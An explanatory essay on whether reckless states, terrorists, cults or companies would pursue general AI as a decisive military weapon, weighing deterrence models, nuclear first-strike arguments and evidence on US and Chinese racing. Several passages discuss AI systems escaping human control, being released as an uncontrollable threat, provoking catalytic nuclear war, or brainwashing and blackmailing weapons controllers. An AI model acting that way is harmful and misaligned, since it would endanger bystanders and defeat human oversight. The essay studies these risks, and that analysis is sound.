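# Would irrational or non-state actors pursue general AI as a decisive weapon, and how dangerous would that be?

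## What do "general AI", "decisive weapon" and "irrational actor" mean?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Since the 1990s some writers on security have asked how such a system would change the balance of military power. Some expect that whoever builds it first could defeat every rival, including nuclear powers, or could at least become too dangerous to attack. If they are right, that prospect might tempt a reckless government, a terrorist group or a cult to build one. Such a builder might work hastily, give the system a badly chosen objective and then find that nobody can switch it off. People who discuss this danger often misunderstand one another because they use "general AI", "decisive" and "irrational" in several senses.

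### General AI and superintelligence

The term had a military meaning early on. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), one of the first papers to use it, is about arms races. It describes systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints this definition beside later ones. OpenAI defines AGI commercially, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a stricter test, under which OpenAI reaches AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine could meet either Gubrud's definition or the profit test without meeting the other.

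*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this with adapted versions of the exams psychologists give to people, covering ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, since replaced by newer models, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions, arguing that human thinking is not general either, and prefers to measure how fast a system learns new tasks. That may well be right, but it matters less for war, because an army only needs the system to do the job, whether or not it counts as general.

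Superintelligence is more capable than general AI and far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Even specialists conflate the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps journal, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as names for the same thing. The difference matters because a machine that only equals skilled people gives its owner more skilled labour, which a large rival might match with its own. The strongest claims about decisive weapons assume superintelligence. However, the distinction is less clear when there are very many human-level AIs. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, asks what the US government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers,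 each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. None of them would be superhuman, but together they could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks.

Forecasts of both shortened sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found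 most informative. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would put it past general AI and close to superintelligence. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on these forecasts, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

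Whether today's models already qualify as general AI depends on which tasks one counts. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and grades each task by how long the people took. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended that collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Military work includes tasks whose results a computer can check at once, such as writing code to break into a server, and tasks that require judgement, such as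 planning a war, where the plan can be tested only by fighting.

### Winning and deterring

A government might want general AI in order to beat its enemies, or only in order to be left alone.

The first aim is called a decisive strategic advantage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. This is a very demanding standard, because the rest of the world includes countries with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore separates "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Only a strategic monopoly would end the contest, so the "decisive wonder weapon" Mitre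 warned of might not be decisive. His example was a crushing first strike on an enemy's computer networks, and a country could suffer such a strike and still have missile submarines at sea.

A deterrent requires much less than a decisive weapon. North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a small fraction of the size of the American one and could not win a war against the United States, but it makes invading North Korea far more dangerous. A builder who wants only a deterrent can come third in a technology race and still succeed, while third place is almost useless to one who wants a decisive advantage. Secrecy helps an attacker, who gains from surprise, but it defeats the purpose of a deterrent, which works only if the other side knows about it.

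Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explains the two standard ways of doing this. (MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.) Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment leaves the actor worse off even if the act succeeds, as when economic sanctions would outweigh an invader's gain from taking territory.

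A simple inequality holds both. A would-be attacker goes ahead when

p × G > q × C

where p is the chance of success, G the value of success, q the chance that the defender carries out its threat, and C the cost if it does. Denial lowers p. Punishment raises C, or makes the threat more believable and so raises q. Suppose G is 100, p is 0.5, C is 60 and q is 0.5. The expected gain is 50, the expected cost is 30, and the attack goes ahead. Weapons for the ally that cut p to 0.2 would stop it, because the expected gain falls to 20. A firmer threat that lifted q to 0.9 would also stop it, because the expected cost rises to 54. All four numbers are the attacker's own estimates and values. The defender may see the matter quite differently, and that is where arguments about irrationality begin.

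### Four things people call irrational

An actor is instrumentally rational if it chooses means that fit its goals and evidence, whatever those goals are. By that standard, many of the governments and groups that people call irrational are rational. People use "irrational" for at least four different conditions, each of which affects a different part of the inequality.

An actor may misjudge the facts. In April 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain to protest and negotiate but not to fight. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in June. The Argentine leaders cared about the consequences, but their estimate of q was far too low. A threat can deter an actor like this if it is plain and comes early enough to correct the mistake. It is much less likely to deter a leader who refuses to hear bad news.

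Other decisions look mad for a country but make sense for the person who takes them. North Korea's rulers kept funding their army and missiles through the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least several hundred thousand people. In their calculation, G and C reflected the family's hold on power, and the population's hunger counted for little. Deterrence works on such rulers when it threatens what they value, such as their own safety or the army's loyalty. Sanctions that fall mainly on ordinary people may have little effect on them. The danger grows when a ruler expects to lose power anyway, because further punishment then adds little to the loss.

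Al-Qaeda's leaders are an example of a third condition, the coherent pursuit of extreme goals. They spent years preparing the attacks of 11 September 2001, chose targets carefully and trained pilots. Osama bin Laden then hid for almost ten years, which suggests he did not ignore risk. The group differed from most people in how it valued mass killing, assigning it a very large G where most would assign a large negative number. Denial can deter such a group, since it wants its operations to succeed and will tend to avoid those it expects to fail. Punishment can deter it only to the extent that it has something it hates to lose, such as territory, money or its leaders' lives.

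Unlike the men who sent them, the nineteen hijackers were indifferent to their own survival, so a threat to kill them would have added nothing to C. Denial could still have had some effect, since they meant to hit buildings and not merely to die, and a locked cockpit door would have hindered them. Denial would not deter the rare person whose goal is the attempt itself, whatever the outcome.

Of these four, only misjudgement can be irrational in the strict sense of failing to weigh costs and benefits coherently, and only when the actor ignores evidence it has. An honest mistake based on poor information is still instrumentally rational. *Refining MAIM* requires only that the other side take costs and benefits into account, even imperfectly, for deterrence to be possible. Threats cannot deter an actor that doesn't consider them at all, so the only remedy is to prevent it from getting the means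 to act. Historians and political scientists have long disputed how many real leaders come close to that description.

### Companies are non-state actors too

A non-state actor is any organisation or person that is not a government, so the term covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as terrorists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues count several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. Mitre told the senators that one difficulty with the technology is that government is not developing it. Non-state actors are therefore already pursuing general AI, and in the United States they are ahead of the government. It remains open whether any of them would want it as a weapon, and whether they can stop others from taking it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an advanced model,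 and perhaps the finished model too.

The common label "rogue actors" is also confusing. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses it for both terrorist groups and small pariah states, but an opponent can threaten North Korea's territory, army and ruling family, while a cell of ten people has hardly anything comparable to threaten. "Sanctioned state" is a more neutral name for countries such as North Korea and Iran, which are largely cut off from advanced chips and trade.

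### Belief, desire, access, control

An actor will end up with general AI as a decisive weapon only if it believes general AI is decisive, wants it, can get it, and then keeps control of it.

The belief can lead someone to start a project even if it is false, and many experts do not share it. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine is that the first builder of superintelligence will gain power over everyone else. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work without letting any one side prevail militarily, so a government that accepts it has ordinary economic reasons to build AI but no special military one. The extinction doctrine is largely the same as the dominance doctrine on the speed and power of AI, but holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and end up extinct or permanently subjugated. Anyone who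 accepts the extinction doctrine has no reason to build superintelligence as a weapon unless they want that result.

An actor may believe that general AI would be a decisive weapon and still not want it. A separatist movement that wants one province may have no use for world domination, and a state that feels safe behind its nuclear arsenal may judge the race too dangerous to join. Getting access takes money, chips and skilled staff, or a successful theft. Control depends on engineering, and misjudgement does the most harm here because a builder who correctly expects the machine to be powerful may wrongly expect it to obey.

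Each condition matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an actor has an even chance of meeting each one. It then has a one in eight chance of meeting the first three (belief, desire and access), without which it never obtains general AI. It has a one in sixteen chance of obtaining general AI and keeping control of it, and the same chance of obtaining it and losing control. If it loses control, its makers can no longer correct or stop a powerful system that endangers bystanders as much as the enemies they built it to defeat.

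## Could general AI decide a conflict or deter an attack?

General AI is software, so people who think it could decide a war mostly expect it to do so by helping its user attack an enemy's computers, find hidden nuclear weapons, block missiles, or develop new weapons faster than anyone can counter them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a line that Amadori and colleagues quote in their account of decisive strategic advantage.

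*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner is right only if two conditions hold. The first developer would have to make a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects, or see where it was heading and interfere. The leap would also have to destroy a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman claim that the case for racing to superintelligence depends on both conditions, but not that either holds. Of the two tiers that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, subnuclear dominance requires only the leap, while a strategic monopoly requires both conditions.

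### Four routes to dominance

The cyberattack that Mitre called a "wonder weapon" would stop the victim from striking back in kind, but not from launching nuclear missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore put a weapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure in the subnuclear tier. To prevent nuclear retaliation, the attacker would also have to disable the networks that detect an incoming strike and carry the order to launch. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the American network consists of more than 150 systems and that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Even disabling every network might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country. Sam Winter-Levy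 of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom the podcast also interviewed, thinks computer networks are where AI is most likely to matter and where its effect is hardest to assess, but suggests that an attack on them would mostly give the attacker time for other strikes.

To succeed with those other strikes, an attacker would have to find all of its target's nuclear weapons. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine has probably lost whatever it hoped to win. AI could help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. But the oceans are vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. China and Russia also keep missiles on trucks that move from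 one hiding place to another. AI looks more useful for finding these, because the United States already collects more data than its analysts can study. However, decoys and netting over roads are cheap ways to protect the missiles, and they don't require good AI.

Destroying every target is hard even when the chance of destroying each one is high. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker would destroy all 110 only about a third of the time (0.99 to the power 110 is 0.33). For a 90% chance of complete success, it would need a 99.9% chance against each target. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor might expose a whole fleet or a good decoy might fool every sensor. The outcome would therefore be closer to all or nothing, but no easier to predict.

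An attacker with a good missile shield would not need to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike, because the shield could stop the few that survived. Present defences are far from able to do this. An interceptor has to tell a warhead apart from decoys and hit it within half an hour of launch, while it is travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

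The best argument that AI could change this is economic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each weapon the other adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country far ahead in AI could then afford dense satellite surveillance, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

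These figures do not quite support the conclusion. Pimpale illustrates the reversal with a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut in cost. The forecast tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and the rival would still have its decoys. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so even if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing, parts and materials. This is conceivable, since a device that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But the lead in AI would have to last through years of construction, which the rival could watch.

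Faster weapons research is the vaguest of the proposed routes and the hardest to dismiss. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation, including weapons nobody has thought of yet. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a new way to break codes. Pursuing one promising idea might take the team a year and cost about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they would be worth using even if each idea were far less likely to work. Generous and colleagues say that no theory predicts what 100,000 such agents would find. The method suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as codebreaking, but a plan to destroy a nuclear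 arsenal could be fully tested only by going to war.

### Countermeasures, and what nobody can foresee

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that any of these routes would overcome nuclear deterrence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. For most of the threats he considers, he offers a countermeasure that needs no advanced AI. A country can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, disperse its forces and add decoys. It can also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, since no intelligence can predict the result without information it lacks. If an enemy's missile shield works, the country can smuggle its bombs in or deliver them another way, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered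 torpedo partly for this reason. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, and he offers no answer to one that could detect every smuggled bomb.

Fearon also argues that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time and at the same moment, and there would be no earlier attempts from which to estimate the odds. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the estimate matters so much. A nuclear power is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the prize is worth

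V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If π is 0.99, the strike pays once the prize is worth about 20. If π is 0.9, the prize must be worth about 122, and if π is 0.5 it must be worth 1,020. A leader who cannot tell 0.99 from 0.9 therefore has little idea whether the strike is worth making. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that this restraint disappears in a race to general AI, because the loser would have no credible way to hit back. Fearon disputes exactly that assumption, so the model cannot settle the matter.

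Fearon's critics answer that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would invent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubted the value of trying to define something nobody can yet conceive of, but Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

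They are right, and this weakens any list of countermeasures, because people can only prepare for dangers they have thought of. The point is much weaker against the coin toss, or against physical limits in general. The lack of rehearsal is a harder case. A superintelligence might know that its plan would work, but a president would have to take its word. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president probably would not, but one willing to gamble might, as might one whose system had been right about everything else for a year.

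Some leaders might also settle for less than complete success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists over whether partial success is worth having. Many academics think destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal is pointless because the remaining 10% would still be devastating, but American policy has long treated the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. A leader who thinks that way assigns a lower value to D and will strike for a smaller gain. The fear of such a strike is dangerous even if nobody attempts one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that states unsure whether their weapons would survive move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

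### Slow factories, theft and the use of victory

According to Fearon, turning a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a real one requires factories, production methods, training, and thousands of small decisions that people and departments disagree about. Mitre likewise told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

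A superintelligence might shorten the delay, but how much would depend on the capability being built. A missile shield or a network of sensors across the oceans would take years to build, and rivals would see it coming. Software that gets more out of the data a country already collects could come into use much sooner, and Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not notice. Fearon's countermeasures could all be sound and still come too late, because the threatened country may also be slow. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

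The leader also has to keep its secrets. The Manhattan Project leaked key information about the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, and Katzke and Futerman think a capable state could steal a trained model and close much of the gap at little cost. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and theft would not help if the leader could strike within weeks of its breakthrough. But the more slowly factories turn AI into weapons, the longer rivals have to steal it, so slow production and espionage together make a lasting lead much less likely than either would alone.

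Even a clear victory might not bring control. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says this was not for lack of military capacity. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. These cases are good evidence about governments that care what their own public thinks and hope to leave a working state behind. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could supply the information and labour that occupiers have lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. None of this evidence applies to a group that wants to kill its enemies rather than govern them.

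A strategic monopoly therefore looks unlikely unless the leap is very fast. The forecasts of November 2026 make such a leap in AI harder to rule out, but they concern software, not submarines or factories. A subnuclear advantage is much more plausible and would matter a good deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that America's nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian nuclear strike. A country with a large lead in AI could win a series of wars like that without invading a nuclear power.

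### Can AI deter?

North Korea's nuclear weapons discourage an invasion and also help it resist coercion. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but still have little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about. Other countries know that North Korea has nuclear weapons because it has tested several.

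AI offers no such obvious test. Dumbacher (2025) observes in *The Path of Most Resistance* that bystanders cannot see information technology at work. Arms control, by contrast, has historically relied on things that outsiders can count or watch. A cyberweapon is even harder to demonstrate, because the attack depends on a weakness that the target does not know about. If the owner keeps the weapon secret, it deters nobody, but once the owner has demonstrated it, the target can repair the weakness and the weapon may no longer work.

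Better defence avoids this problem. A country can announce that it has used AI to find and repair weaknesses in its networks, and an attacker learns nothing useful from the announcement. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders on the battlefield too, because attackers have to cross open ground watched by sensors and drones. This is deterrence by denial, so it can work even on people who do not fear death. But it is expensive, and Weisiger expects that armies using AI in battle would constantly have to replace lost equipment. A poor country with few factories would benefit much less. No foreseeable defence would stop a large nuclear attack.

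Threatening to attack in return is cheaper but harder to make convincing. Demonstrating a cyberattack can reveal the weakness it uses, though a government could avoid this by, for instance, breaking into its own systems in front of witnesses. General AI might also find new weaknesses so quickly that revealing one would hardly matter. But the target can use AI to look for the same weaknesses, and nobody yet knows which side would have the advantage. Winter-Levy calls the results of using sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear states "extremely mixed", and adds that this is generous. The victim must also know whom to punish. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, stresses that covert attacks can make this impossible.

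Vague suspicion may still help prevent war. Fearon suggests that commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated their systems will lose confidence in almost any complex operation, and this could make them slower to start a war. For a state that already has nuclear weapons, AI might do more by strengthening its nuclear threats. A threat to retaliate automatically is easier to believe than one that a frightened leader has to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

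The most extreme threat would be to release an uncontrollable AI system unless the enemy backed down. It resembles a nuclear threat that Goldstein and Salib describe, in which a weak state hides a stockpile of bombs in a remote place and promises to detonate them all, perhaps wrecking the world's climate, if anyone tries to destroy it. Bombs are better suited to this kind of threat because everybody knows what they do and they stay where they are until someone sets them off. An AI system kept ready for release might escape by accident, and nobody can know beforehand how much harm it would do. Governments may manage to contain a system that is only as capable as skilled people, but a superintelligent one endangers its owner as much as the enemy from the moment it exists.

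Such a threat would also give every other country, including friendly ones, a reason to destroy the system first. It works only until the system is released, because after that the enemy can no longer protect itself by giving way. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten. Strategists call a conflict between two nuclear powers that a third party provokes a "catalytic war", and *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) extends the idea to uncontrolled AI. A state that released such a system to avoid defeat might therefore also provoke a nuclear war.

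Few people would believe this threat from an ordinary government, which has too much to lose. They might believe it from a leader with a reputation for madness or a cult that welcomes catastrophe. But a cult that wants the catastrophe has no reason to hold it back in return for concessions, so its threat would be credible but useless for bargaining.

### What a weak actor would gain

A weak state that fears invasion would be safer with nuclear weapons than with general AI, and one that already has them, like North Korea, would gain little protection from adding general AI. General AI would help such a state more with smaller aims, such as stealing money, sabotaging a rival's industry or backing rebels in a neighbouring country. Nuclear weapons are no help with these because nobody believes that a government would start a nuclear war over them. Cyberattacks and propaganda suit these aims well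 because a government can use them often, on a small scale, and deny that it did.

General AI would also supply skilled labour. Goldstein and Salib cite the suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that each data centre could hold a "country of geniuses". A small state with few scientists would gain proportionately more from such a data centre than the United States would, provided it could get the chips. Nuclear weapons offer no similar benefit, because they use up scientists and money and produce only fear.

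Nuclear weapons have so far been out of reach for armed groups because they require uranium or plutonium, large plants and years of work. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, though running it takes computing power. It could help a small group make other weapons. Fearon considers this more worrying than any wonder weapon and expects AI to widen access to biological and chemical weapons in particular. These would not give a group dominance, and they would make poor deterrents, since an infectious disease can spread to the group's own supporters. A group that wants to cause mass death may not care about either drawback. Fearon thinks it obvious that if general AI let individuals everywhere make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

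## Who is trying to build general AI, and is it rational to race for it?

Nearly everyone who is openly trying to build general AI works for a company. Governments buy from these companies and regulate them lightly, but there is little public sign that any government is building general AI as a weapon. Still, even a rational government may rush to build a machine that it thinks could kill everybody if it expects a rival to build one first.

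### From university projects to a handful of companies

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has twice tried to list every project that aims at general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better search methods, which showed that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

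Few of these projects had military connections. Fitzgerald and colleagues found them at nine of the projects active in 2020, down from ten in 2017, counting any connection, even a grant for research with no military purpose. Most of the nine did basic research funded by US military agencies. Cyc, run by a Texan company, went further and worked for US defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis. A company that grew out of Soar, a University of Michigan project, advertised military uses. Two projects run by the Chinese state had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Singapore's defence research agency once ran its own project, which seems to have lapsed when its leader left. None of the projects gave military advantage as its goal.

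This is good evidence that no army was openly pursuing general AI as a decisive weapon in 2020, but weak evidence about secret programmes, because the survey used only public information, mostly in English. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not establish whether 61 of the 72 projects had military links.

The number of projects was also a poor guide to who would succeed. The largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI, are still among the leaders, while most of the others have had little influence on the models people use today. Anthropic did not exist yet; its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start it (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

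The leading American developers are now Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta is also building advanced models. The US government is becoming a more important customer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite Pentagon awards made in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. They think the government could obtain strategic capabilities this way while the companies stayed independent.

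Foreign governments may see little difference between AI companies and the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. Some company heads have encouraged this view. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and so bring about what he called an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security.

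Amodei wanted this superiority for democratic governments rather than for Anthropic, but a company that built a superintelligence would have it before any government did. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the system could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A company could therefore become dangerous in this way without planning to build a weapon. This would depend partly on how quickly the state noticed and who could give the system orders.

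### Is the United States racing?

The best-known official call for a race came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI. Soon afterwards, Katzke and Futerman thought the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which is a different aim from reaching superintelligence first.

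The language has since become more competitive. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. Neither remark defines winning, and a president who expected AI mainly to make the country richer could have said the same things.

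The government's actions fit a race to superintelligence less well. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In early 2025 its cost-cutting programme targeted all federal employees still on probation. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of those who worked on AI. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate every other would be unlikely to let its main rival buy advanced chips or to dismiss its own experts.

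The events of May 2026 are further evidence of this. *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026), published during the president's visit to Beijing, reported that the White House, which had opposed almost any regulation of AI, had begun to speak differently. The administration was considering an executive order after the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Trump then postponed signing the order, saying it would hurt the AI industry (AP, *Trump says he is postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes last-minute calls to the president from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser.

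The American government is competing for a technological and commercial lead, and it leaves companies to develop general AI. There is only weak evidence that it is racing for a decisive weapon. But Chinese officials have to judge American intentions from the same speeches and reports, and they have more reason to assume that the United States is racing for one.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no clear sign of a race to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much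 of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes that story. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 32 general AI projects based in the United States and five in China. Six projects operated in both countries, which suggested cooperation more than rivalry.

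Some contrary evidence shows growing interest in powerful AI and gives good reason to expect more, but it falls well short of showing that Beijing has begun a crash programme. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Patell and Guest cite other work showing that some people outside the United States also want to build powerful AI. In September 2025, announcing a volume on the race that it had commissioned with RAND, Perry World House said the contest between the United States and China was likely to intensify as part of their wider rivalry.

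The Chinese government keeps many secrets, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the lack of public evidence of a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think such a project would be difficult to hide, since it would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers whose movements others could track. If they are right, the absence of these signs is some evidence that no project exists. But a company could use the same data centres to sell chatbots, so outsiders might see the buildings without knowing their purpose.

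China was most likely not racing for superintelligence in late 2026, though this could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, even if that story was false at first.

### The companies ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed on social media. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories took the same side within nine hours. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss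 urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel).

Under Amodei's plan, companies would permanently give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Democratic governments would help companies coordinate, and would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting the evaluators, and that Amodei acknowledged that getting China's cooperation would be hard. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

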